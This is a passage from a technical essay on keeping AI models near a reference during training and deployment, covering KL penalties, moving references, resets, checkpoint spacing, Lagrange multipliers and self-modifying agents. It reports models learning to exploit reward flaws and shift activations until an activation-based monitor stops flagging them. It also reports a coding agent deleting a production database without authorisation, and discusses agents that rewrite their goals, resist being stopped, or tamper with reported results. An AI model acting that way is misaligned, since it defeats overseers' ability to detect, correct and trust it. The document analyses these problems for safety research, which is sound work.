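A direction can therefore be accurate enough for steering but too inaccurate to serve as an anchor. A single push along it still moves the trait in proportion to c. Yoo and colleagues found that, across nine languages, steering towards the assistant cut harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and using each language's own axis made a difference of only about two percentage points. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that trait directions from very early in the training of OLMo-3-7B could steer the finished model, even though their cosine with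 the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

A trait may also lack a single direction. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates that the activations for different characters lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), the directions for refusing requests and for a compliant character were both almost perpendicular to the assistant axis, with cosines between −0.12 and 0.13. Movement along either would hardly change the value that a cap on the axis limits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method cannot extract a direction for some traits, although a vector from a related model can sometimes be used instead.

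### When training pulls the other way

A developer could use the same measurements as a penalty during training, but the model can then learn to satisfy the measurement while keeping the behaviour that the penalty was meant to remove. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested a penalty based on a detector that read the model's activations for signs that it was exploiting flaws in its reward. In most runs, the model still learned to exploit those flaws. The models first found exploits that the detector had missed from the beginning. Later, their activations shifted so that the detector no longer flagged the behaviour.

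Updating the detector helps with the second problem. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a detector fixed at the start gradually stopped flagging harmful answers, while detectors refitted during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees to follow the changing activations. Harmful and harmless answers remained distinguishable throughout. But refitting requires new, correctly labelled examples, so the anchor again depends on outside judgement. Even an accurate detector leaves the reward for the bad behaviour in place. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a constraint on only the weights or only the activations can be bypassed through the other, so it constrains both.

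Capping a finished model avoids this contest because its weights are fixed, so no training teaches it to evade the cap. Capping could also weaken the loop through the conversation record, since fewer out-of-character replies enter the context. But the weights change if developers later retrain the model on its own conversations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that training on the outputs of a steered model moves the new model's activations in the direction of the steering. Retraining might therefore build either the drift or the cap's correction into the weights, depending on whether the conversations were drifted or capped.

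## Periodic resets and references that move

Penalties and caps act on a model continuously. Developers can also intervene periodically with what they call a reset, a word that covers two operations with opposite effects. *Restoring the model* copies the reference back into the model, which removes the deviation. *Updating the reference* copies the model into the reference. This leaves the model unchanged but reduces the measured deviation to zero, because any drift so far has become part of the anchor.

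### How long a model can run before it needs restoring

Suppose a deviation x₀ remains just after the model is restored, and grows at rate a. After t steps it is x₀e^(at), so it reaches a limit X after

T = ln(X/x₀)/a

steps. A deviation of 0.02 that grows at 0.05 per step reaches 0.2 after about 46 steps. Raising the limit to 0.4 adds only 14 steps, while doubling the growth rate halves the interval to 23.

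A steady bias b shortens the interval to

T = (1/a) ln[(X + b/a)/(x₀ + b/a)].

With a bias of b = 0.005, the deviation reaches 0.2 after 18 steps. Restoring the model perfectly (x₀ = 0) extends this only to 22 steps, because the bias immediately starts a new deviation. The growth rate can also change during training, as it did in Ding's Transformer, so a safe reset schedule has to be based on the highest plausible rate.

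Restoring a model from a saved copy on a schedule doesn't require measuring its deviation. It works however far the model has drifted, even outside the basin where a penalty would pull it back. But it discards everything the model has learned since the copy was saved. That loss may matter little in a conversation. In Shnaidman's experiment, deleting the turns in which the user had applied pressure restored normal behaviour in every case. In training, restoring the whole model would make the run pointless, so training methods restore only part of it.

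### Keeping part of what the model has learned

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, keeps a moving average of the model's weights during training. Each reset replaces the model with the average and the average with the initial model. Because the average lags behind the model, a reset undoes much of the recent drift, but the model recovers its performance quickly. In tests on translation, film reviews and a technical question-answering chatbot, the method balanced reward and drift better than competing methods.

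The linear equation shows how often such resets have to come. Suppose the average moves a share μ of the way towards the model at each step, and a cycle of n steps begins with the model at deviation x₀ and the average at zero. At the end of the cycle, the average has a deviation of

x₀ μ[(1+a)ⁿ − (1−μ)ⁿ]/(a+μ),

and the model starts the next cycle from there. With a = 0.05 and μ = 0.01, a 20-step cycle leaves the model at 0.31x₀, so the deviation shrinks from cycle to cycle. It still shrinks slightly with 38 steps, but with 39 it grows. An average that has had too long to catch up with a drifting model is no longer a useful place to return to.

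Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, train several copies of a model separately on the same reward, merge the copies' weights, and then move the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting point. Merging works because models fine-tuned from the same start are usually connected by a path of weights that also perform well. The developer chooses how much of the change to keep, from none, which returns the starting model, to all of it, which gives a high reward and a large KL divergence. In tests on Gemma 7B, the method achieved higher rewards than ordinary training at the same KL divergence, though each round requires several training runs.

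When rounds are repeated, each one starts from the previous round's result and moves back towards that result, not towards the original model. If every round adds a change d in the same direction and keeps half of it, the deviation is 5d after ten rounds and continues to rise. If each round instead moved halfway back to the original model, it would halve the whole accumulated deviation, which would settle at d. At the end, Ramé and colleagues blend the final model with the original to choose a balance between reward and divergence.

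### Spacing checks over a long task

For an agent in the middle of a task, the equivalent of a reset is a checkpoint, where a person or program compares the work with an outside reference and corrects it before the agent continues. Li and colleagues calculate the spacing of checkpoints from the agent's reliability. They divide the task into units, such as one cycle of editing, testing and retrying some code. If each unit is correct with probability at least p when all the earlier ones were correct, a segment of L units is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. Requiring that probability to be at least τ gives a maximum spacing of

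L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the spacing is 13 units. Raising p to 0.99 increases the spacing to 68 units, and raising τ to 0.9 instead reduces it to 2. These values are illustrative, and developers would have to measure p for their own system.

By this formula, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the spacing to about a third. Li and colleagues cite roughly consistent measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 55 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 20 minutes.

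Checkpoints can fail as well. Suppose each one leaves correct work alone and repairs incorrect work with probability at least q. The chance that at least one of k checkpoints lets an error through is then at most

1 − [p^L + (1−p^L)q]^k.

A task of 100 units with a checkpoint every 13 needs eight checkpoints. The bound depends heavily on the quality of the checks, rising from 3.8% at q = 0.99 to 33% at q = 0.90. It also rises with the length of the task, and even at q = 0.99 it passes 50% after about 140 checkpoints.

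A single check at the end of the same 100-unit task has a smaller bound, 1.0% instead of 3.8%, but that doesn't make it safer. The 1.0% counts only errors that remain at the end, while the 3.8% counts every failure at a checkpoint, including those that the agent or a later check repairs.

The formula requires p to hold for every history in which the earlier units were correct, but gradual drift can make later units less reliable before it causes any visible error. If p is 0.99 at the start of a segment but might fall to 0.90, the guarantee must be calculated with 0.90, which cuts the spacing from 68 units to 6.

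### Updating the reference as a ratchet

In the two-answer example, a penalty whose reference moved every round let the model approach certainty. A two-line proof gives the general rule. With a fixed reward R, the optimum of one round multiplies the reference probability of each output y by exp(R(y)/β), up to a constant that makes the total 1. If the second round uses the first round's model as its reference, it multiplies by the same factor again:

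π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(R(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) exp(2R(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". After n rounds,

πₙ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(nR(y)/β),

which is exactly the optimum of a single round from the original reference with a penalty of β/n. The table applies this to a behaviour that starts with probability 0.1 and earns one unit more than the alternatives, with β = 0.5.

| Round | Probability | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original (nats) |
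|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.01 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.002 | 2.30 |

A developer who monitors only the divergence from the latest reference would see it fall almost to zero while the behaviour became dominant. With a fixed reference, the probability would stay at 0.45 however long training continued. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed reference's influence on the optimum never fades. Many recipes also use *clipping*, which discourages large changes from the previous policy, but the same paper notes that it does not impose a hard global limit on how far the policy can move.

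The ratchet also explains why the moving-reference penalty in He and colleagues' majority-voting theorem slows sharpening without stopping it. Each complete round multiplies the leading answer's odds by e^(1/β), which is above 1 however large β is. Suppose the leading answer starts with probability 0.60 and β is 10, a very strong penalty. A fixed reference would hold the probability at 0.62, but with the moving reference it passes 0.99 after 42 complete rounds.

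### References that follow slowly

A reference can also move a little at every step. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, it is an exponential moving average of the model's weights, which keeps a share η of its previous value at each step and takes the rest from the current model. Consider one direction in which the reward pushes the model by a constant g per step, while the penalty pulls it back by c times its distance from the reference. According to the paper's equations, that distance settles at g/(1−η+c). The model therefore continues to move by

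g(1−η)/(1−η+c)

per step. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.04, it moves at a fifth of the speed it would have without a penalty. It stops only if η is 1, which means a fixed reference. If c exceeds 1+η, the correction overshoots by more each time and the distance swings out of control.

When the drift reinforces itself, a moving reference loses the threshold that made a fixed one effective. In this worked example, x is the model's deviation, y is the reference's deviation, and μ is the rate at which the reference follows:

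dx/dt = ax − k(x−y) and dy/dt = μ(x−y).

Any k greater than a holds the model if the reference is fixed, but no value of k does if the reference moves. In that case, the product of the combined system's two growth rates is −aμ, which is negative for any positive a and μ, so one of the growth rates must be positive.

| Reference, with a = 0.10 | Strength of the pull, k | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | doubles about every 7 steps |
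| Fixed | 0.15 | deviation dies out |
| Follows at 1% a step | 0.15 | doubles about every 51 steps |
| Follows at 1% a step | 0.50 | doubles about every 286 steps |

A reference that moves slowly delays drift, which may be enough for a short training run. Elastic Reset can do better because it periodically returns its average to the initial model. Without a return to some fixed point, a stronger penalty only postpones the drift.

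### When to update the reference on purpose

Developers often want the model to move away from its reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies prolonged training on reasoning tasks, reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that updates become smaller and smaller. To let the model keep improving, the training program periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. It also restarts the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past updates.

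*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the reference at regular intervals to let the model shorten its answers gradually. It rewards correct answers more when the reasoning is shorter, and a model that changes too quickly under this reward can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

Moving references have improved results on tasks with an outside check. A small Qwen model trained with GRPO scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems when the reference was an average, compared with 50.8% when it was fixed. On questions that required a search engine, a similar change raised another Qwen model's average score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Training all the weights still required a small penalty to prevent collapse, even with a moving reference.

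Human preferences can also provide the outside signal. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) updated the reference model during DPO, either a little at each step or completely at fixed intervals. During training, both the preferred and the rejected answers often become less probable, and some of their probability goes to text unlike anything in the training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this is hard to reverse once the model is far from its reference, because the loss is nearly flat there. They also argue that updating the reference restores the curvature.

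On a test of chat answers judged by GPT-4, completely updating the reference model every 32 steps raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 27.7%. Gains were less consistent elsewhere. With gradual updates, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model won 35.0% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO on one set of dialogues and lost 40.6%. At the same divergence from the original model, models trained with updated references generally gave answers that GPT-4 rated higher, but their best results came when they had drifted further from that original anchor.

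By the ratchet equation, dividing β by the round number has the same optimum as updating the reference each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that updating the reference did better in its tests, and suggests this is because the latest reference keeps the model in a region where the reward model has so far been reliable, while a weaker penalty tied to the original model does not. The equation covers only the optimum, but the result of training that stops short of it also depends on the path. In a run of fixed total length, longer intervals between updates gave a better balance of true reward and divergence.

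Updating the reference makes sense when the reward comes from an outside check, because repeated updates amplify whatever the reward favours. Suppose a checker overrates a trick, giving it 0.05 units more reward than an honest answer. At β = 0.5, a fixed reference limits the increase in the trick's odds to about 11%. After 100 rounds of updated references, its odds are 22,000 times as high as at the start. The outside check therefore has to be accurate enough that its errors stay tolerable after being amplified. If the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, the model would supply both the reward and the reference, and neither would stay fixed.

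Even an accurate check covers only the traits it measures. The other traits receive no systematic push, but nothing pulls them back after each update, so they follow a random walk. A developer can limit this by keeping the original model, measuring the total divergence from it, and testing each proposed reference for abilities and behaviour that the reward leaves out.

Training can drift away from even a good new reference. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training from the best version of a model that had begun to get worse, and used that version as the reference. None of the reverse KL penalty strengths tested made training both stable and productive. The model abandoned valid ways of reasoning that the reference had used, a loss that reverse KL barely penalises, and forward KL rose much higher. The restored model began to lose the same variety again because the training pressure had not changed.

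### What restoring a model leaves behind

Restoring only the weights leaves other state in place that can renew the drift. If the optimiser keeps its running averages, the first updates after the reset can continue in the old direction. An agent that stores memories will read the ones it wrote while drifting, and they can push it the same way again. Fully restoring such an agent means returning its memory to the same date as its weights, which also deletes any useful information it has gathered since.

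Training data can bring the drift back more gradually. Suppose a model had reached a deviation of 0.2 before developers restored it, and text it produced at that deviation makes up a fifth of the next training set. If the rest of the data have no deviation, the average is 0.04. A model that matches this average after training starts with twice the deviation of 0.02 assumed earlier, and reaches 0.2 again after 32 steps instead of 46. Removing the affected text would restore the longer interval, but developers can do that only if they recorded which model produced each text and when.

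Some effects lie outside the system, where a reset cannot undo them. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze. Restoring the agent would not have brought back the data. So in addition to their rule for spacing checkpoints, they require a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the schedule. In their calculation, a repair counts as a success only if no irreversible limit has been broken.

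Changes in people's behaviour can also outlast a reset. Li and colleagues point to research showing that a deployed system's predictions can alter later data. If a video recommender drifts towards sensational clips, for example, its users may come to expect them. If developers then restore last month's version, it will learn from the clicks of an audience that the drifted version helped to shape.

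## Constraints that cap the drift

After a reset, a model starts to drift again because the pressure that moved it has not changed. A penalty opposes that pressure continuously, but the model still settles farther from the anchor when the pressure is stronger. Suppose the reward increases the deviation x with a steady force g, and a quadratic penalty, kx²/2, pulls it back. The two forces balance at x = g/k, so doubling g doubles the deviation. A *constraint* instead limits the deviation to x ≤ d and lets the opposing force vary. With d = 0.2, the deviation settles at 0.2 whether g is 0.05 or 0.10.

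The KL penalty also has a constrained version, which limits the divergence directly instead of fixing β. In the earlier example, a β of 0.5 let a behaviour's probability rise from 0.1 to 0.45, a divergence of 0.41 nats. If the reward advantage doubles and β stays the same, the probability rises to 0.86. If the divergence is instead limited to 0.41 nats, the probability stays at 0.45, and the β needed to hold it there rises to 1.

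A constraint has no effect below its limit, so a system whose reward favours drift will usually end up at the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives this for language-model agents with spending budgets. If developers allow overspending in a share δ of runs and the constraint is active, training settles on overspending in exactly that share.

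### The multiplier as a record of violations

The usual way to enforce a constraint is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, μ, which sets the penalty on each unit of deviation. The training program maximises gx − μ(x−d). After each step it adds η(x−d) to μ, where η is a small constant, but keeps μ from falling below zero. The multiplier is therefore a running total of past violations, reduced by any periods below the limit. It rises while x is above d and settles only when x equals d and μ equals g. If g later doubles, x exceeds d for a while, μ rises to the new value of g, and x returns to d.

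A fixed penalty cannot hold a system exactly at its anchor. *Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1988) compares a penalty to a rubber band, which always stretches a little when another force pulls on it.

A running total responds late. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains that a multiplier can rise too slowly for the constraint to have any effect, or grow so large during a long violation that it keeps pushing after the system is back within its limit. Resetting the multiplier to zero at that point prevents the second problem, but a noisy measurement can trigger the reset by mistake.

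### Why the multiplier needs an immediate pull

Self-reinforcement makes the delay dangerous. The following derivation is not from a published paper. It adds a multiplier to the linear model, near a limit that is active:

dx/dt = (a−k)x + g − μ and dμ/dt = η(x−d).

The system is at rest when x = d and μ = g − (k−a)d. Let u = x − d be the distance from the limit. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

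d²u/dt² + (k−a) du/dt + ηu = 0,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring. The stiffness of the spring is η and the friction is k−a. Swings around the limit die out if k exceeds a, continue forever if the two are equal, and grow if k is smaller. Raising η makes the swings quicker and at first smaller, but it doesn't change whether they die out. The multiplier removes the steady offset that a penalty leaves, but stability still requires k > a, as it did without a multiplier.

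With a = 0.10, g = 0.05, d = 0.2, η = 0.01 and no restoring term (k = 0), a system that starts at its anchor passes the limit after about three steps and reaches a deviation of 2.5 before the multiplier reverses the drift. When the system returns to the limit, near step 40, the multiplier is seven times the value that would hold it there. The excess drives the deviation below −0.5, where self-reinforcement outweighs the reward's push and carries the system away in the opposite direction. The constraint has no effect there because it limits the deviation only from above.

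A slowly adjusted multiplier therefore cannot hold a self-reinforcing objective on its own. One remedy is to add a term that responds immediately to the current violation. The effective multiplier is then μ + c(x−d), or zero if that is negative. The friction becomes k + c − a, so a large enough c makes it positive even when k is less than a.

| Immediate pull, c (with k = 0) | Highest deviation | Outcome |
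|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | runs away in the opposite direction |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | runs away in the opposite direction |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | settles at 0.2 after shrinking swings |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | settles at 0.2 without swinging |

Even with the strongest pull in the table, the deviation temporarily reaches more than twice the limit. If a single violation could do serious harm, the limit has to be set well inside the acceptable range.

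Platt and Barr proved a more general result for many variables. A multiplier brings the system to its constraint if a matrix that acts as friction is positive in every direction and the system stays within bounds. Adding a strong enough penalty makes that matrix positive near the solution. In one of their examples, recovering a message from a noisy signal, the multiplier alone oscillated endlessly, but adding a penalty with a strength from 0.02 to 2.0 damped the oscillation.

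### PID Lagrangian methods

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. In control engineering, *integral* control responds to accumulated error, *proportional* control to the present error, and *derivative* control to the error's rate of change. An ordinary multiplier has only the integral part. The paper added the other two. Its derivative part responds only when the constrained quantity is rising, so it can act before the system reaches its limit.

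In tests, simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With an ordinary multiplier, the robots' contact with hazards oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the tasks. A multiplier that adjusted faster reduced the oscillations, but it jumped between extremes and the robots learned less. Adding proportional control removed most of the oscillation, and the robots still earned high rewards.

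The later *Saute RL* (2022) was less favourable to PID control, finding no significant difference between it and an ordinary multiplier, even after much tuning. On one driving task, PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). The rewards in both studies came from a fixed outside source, so neither tests whether proportional control can stabilise an objective that reinforces itself.

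### Projection and trust regions

Another approach, *projection*, makes violations impossible by moving the system to the nearest point in an allowed set after each update. If an update would take x from 0.19 to 0.23 and the limit is 0.2, the program sets x to 0.2. The projected system stays in the set for any a and g.

Projection requires a set in which the program can find the nearest allowed point. To keep a model's weights within a distance r of their starting values, the program only has to shrink any longer displacement to length r. But a set defined by behaviour, such as all models that never give a harmful answer, has no such formula. Finding the nearest allowed point can itself be a hard optimisation problem, according to course notes from Georgia Tech. For language models, it would involve searching over every possible response.

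A *trust region* is easier to apply because it limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one, but it doesn't limit the total movement. For small changes, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance moved. Ten steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction cover ten times the distance of one step, so they add up to approximately 100 × 0.01 = 1 nat. Ten steps in unrelated directions would typically add up to only 0.1 nats. Drift resembles the aligned steps, since a self-reinforcing push keeps the same direction. For a model choosing between two answers, ten aligned steps of this size are enough to go from even odds to about 99%. The exact divergence is then 0.66 nats, because the approximation overstates it near certainty.

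Standard GRPO combines clipping, a limit of this kind, with a KL penalty tied to a fixed reference. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models under a safety constraint, sets the KL penalty to zero and relies on clipping alone. This leaves a fixed limit on the safety cost but none on how far the rest of the model's behaviour can drift.

### Early constrained training of language models

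*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to stop a model from over-optimising imperfect rewards. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for wording close to a human reply and another for matching its intent. They used the average of several other text-quality measures as a proxy for human judgement. As either reward rose, this average improved and then declined, and they used the turning points as limits on the rewards.

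Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding both rewards at their turning points. Its multipliers could be negative, so it could push a reward down as well as up. It scored higher than ordinary training with a KL penalty and held up better when training lasted three times as long. A version that maximised the rewards but forbade them to exceed those points did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

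Setting the limits 10% too high or too low reduced the final score. The limits also depended on one another, since the best pair differed from the two limits found separately. Finding them required repeated access to the true measure, so the constraint could hold the model at a useful point only after that point had been found through outside judgement.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harmlessness judgements, then trained Alpaca-7B to maximise reward while a multiplier kept the average cost below a limit. Over three rounds, with new attempts to provoke harmful answers before the second and third, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. People also rated the final model as more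 helpful.

The new prompts and labels probably account for part of that drop. A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the multiplier. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and moderate weights did worse than the multiplier on the two combined.

### Violation rates in newer systems

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path and set a 1% limit on violations of each of three driving rules. The table gives the violation rates on test scenes. PPO is an older training algorithm that needs a second network to estimate future rewards.

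| Method | At-fault collision | Leaving the drivable area | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 9.2% | 33.9% | 10.0% |
| GRPO with multipliers | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| PPO with multipliers | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| GRPO with multipliers, harder scenes | 14.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| PPO with multipliers, harder scenes | 10.5% | 18.8% | 8.8% |

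Multipliers did far better than fixed weights, which made the driving worse than before training. But only one of the twelve rates with multipliers met the 1% limit. The test scenes differed from the training scenes, and the much higher rates on the harder set suggest that a limit learned in one setting carries over poorly to another.

Girgis and colleagues also tried a reward that fell to zero whenever the car broke any rule, but 20% of paths still left the drivable area. A path that broke one rule received the same reward as a path that broke three, so partial improvement did not raise the reward.

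They also found a fault in the obvious way of combining multipliers with GRPO. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If the program adds up the reward and the weighted costs before dividing, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of everything else. In one run, the rule about the drivable area had almost all the weight and the model still did not reach its target. Scaling each cost separately before combining them largely fixed this. A developer who looked only at the multipliers would have overestimated how strongly the constraint was acting.

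The same method worked well on grade-school mathematics, where the reward favoured short answers and correctness was a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of the problems right, with an average of 257 tokens per answer. GDPO, which combines several rewards without multipliers, produced answers half as long, but only 76.8% were correct. Here the constraint prevented a familiar kind of drift, in which the easiest reward to raise increases at the expense of the others.

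Constraints can also apply after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the weights fixed and uses a multiplier to choose among complete responses. The method calculates the multiplier once, so there is no feedback loop with a changing policy to cause oscillation. It gives an exact solution to the average-cost problem when choosing whole responses, but is only a heuristic when steering token by token.

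### Limits that hold only on average

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have an acceptable cost, but that was too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that a model can meet this limit and still give unsafe answers. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, where anything above zero is unsafe, the average is −2.5 and the model passes. They trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training on the average did not make it safer.

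Their alternative counts every negative cost as zero, so safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average becomes 2.5 and the model fails. The number of unsafe answers then fell during training. But because the costs are now never negative, the standard update can never lower the multiplier, which behaves like the gain in an adaptive controller without leakage. Peng and colleagues divide the update by one plus the multiplier. This prevents very large steps, but the reward has less influence on unsafe samples as the multiplier rises.

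*Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives each training example its own multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty, so that the constraint has both an immediate and an accumulated pull. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole range of a model's costs, from its mildest answers to its worst, with that of a reference model. They report that their method produces fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a set of unfamiliar prompts, with similar helpfulness.

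The constraint is weaker than its description suggests, however, because it adds up the improvements at each point in the range and ignores any deterioration. Suppose the costs of the mildest 90% of answers fall by one unit and those of the worst 10% rise by five. The measured improvement is 0.9, so the model could pass even though its worst answers have become much worse. The paper notes that a positive score does not prove improvement throughout the range.

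Sampling adds more uncertainty. If costs have a standard deviation of 5 and a developer measures 1,000 answers, the measured average has to be below about −0.26 to give 95% confidence that the true average is below zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds this kind of guarantee, which Safe RLHF lacks, into training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two multiplier-based methods converge to the best solution, but they can still violate the limit before they converge. In a system that learns from its own outputs, the outputs that violate the limit can enter the next round's data. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy that runs during training to meet the limit, including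 the temporary variants used to gather feedback, and proves that its method achieves this with high probability.

### What the constraint measures

All these guarantees apply to a measured cost. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe. Their main result came from human labels, so it does not depend on that model's errors, but training adjusted the multiplier using only the cost model's scores.

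If a measurement misses a share s of the deviation, a constraint that holds the measured deviation at d holds the true deviation at d/(1−s). With d = 0.2, the true deviation is 0.4 when the measurement misses half of it and 2 when it misses nine-tenths. In both cases the multiplier settles normally and the training log shows the constraint as met. Training can also increase s, as it did when models learned to exploit flaws that an activation detector failed to flag. If the system assesses its own violations, self-reinforcement can affect the measurement as well as the behaviour.

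Constraints do not limit drift in directions that nobody measures. In the driving experiment, GRPO with multipliers reduced violations of all three rules in the standard test scenes, but the planned paths were about a third further from those of human drivers than before reinforcement learning. Some of that change may be harmless or even useful, since people drive in different ways. But no constraint covered it, so the multipliers would not have responded if it had been dangerous.

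## Agents that can change their own goals

Developers apply penalties, resets and constraints from outside the system. An agent that can rewrite its own code or instructions could remove these controls or change the goal they were meant to protect. Whether it stays near its anchor may then depend on whether its current goal gives it a reason to keep that goal.

This matters most for *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system designs its successor. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the legal scholar and computer scientist Jonathan Zittrain asks how anyone would know which successor is better. Developers might ask each new system to refine the definition of "better". The standard would then change with the system, like a reference model that developers update every round, and Zittrain notes that after a few generations the systems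 could be quite different from the original.

### The argument that agents protect their goals

Suppose an agent's goal is to win chess games, and it considers rewriting itself to care about painting instead. It predicts that the rewritten version would win fewer games. Because it judges the change by its current goal, it decides against it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system has a basic drive to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it.

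This drive could also discourage self-improvement, because an agent that cannot verify what an improved successor would pursue has a reason not to build it. Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that AI systems are less likely to improve themselves than most models assume. He notes that such arguments apply even if an AI system has no real desires, as long as it acts as if it did.

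### Foresight and the present goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for cases where it fails. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and either its next policy or its next *utility function*, the rule that scores outcomes. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

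The paper compares three kinds of agent. A *realistic* agent predicts what its modified self would do and scores the results with its present utility function. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future outcome with whatever utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts that changing itself won't change how it acts.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. In the table's illustrative numbers, the agent averages 0.5 per step while it plays to win and 0.1 after the change, when it values all moves equally.

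| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | keeps it |

The realistic agent's 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the current step, before the change takes effect, and 0.9 for all the later ones.

The hedonistic agent's failure is the most dangerous. Once it has rewritten its goal, it may care only about surviving to keep receiving a perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself or to avoid changing, so it may alter itself by accident, like a rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

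Everitt and his co-workers prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Suppose its policy is optimal by the original utility function, but it picks a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. Keeping the old policy would then have a higher expected value, so picking that successor was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to the successor's own choice and to every later successor's. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy and still allows useful changes, such as running the same policy on faster code.

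"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. This result assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and knows what each modification would do. It doesn't cover tampering with the agent's inputs. A chess-playing agent that evaluates changes this way would refuse to rewrite its utility function, but might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins.

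Foresight of this kind stops the agent from choosing to change its present goal, but it is not strictly a restoring term because it does not bring back a goal that something else has changed. If further training accidentally shifts the utility function, the agent will judge its next change by the shifted version, so the protection acts like a penalty with a moving reference.

### What small errors of choice can do

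No real agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best achievable value by up to a small amount ε. They prove that after t steps, the policy now in charge can lose, on average, as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

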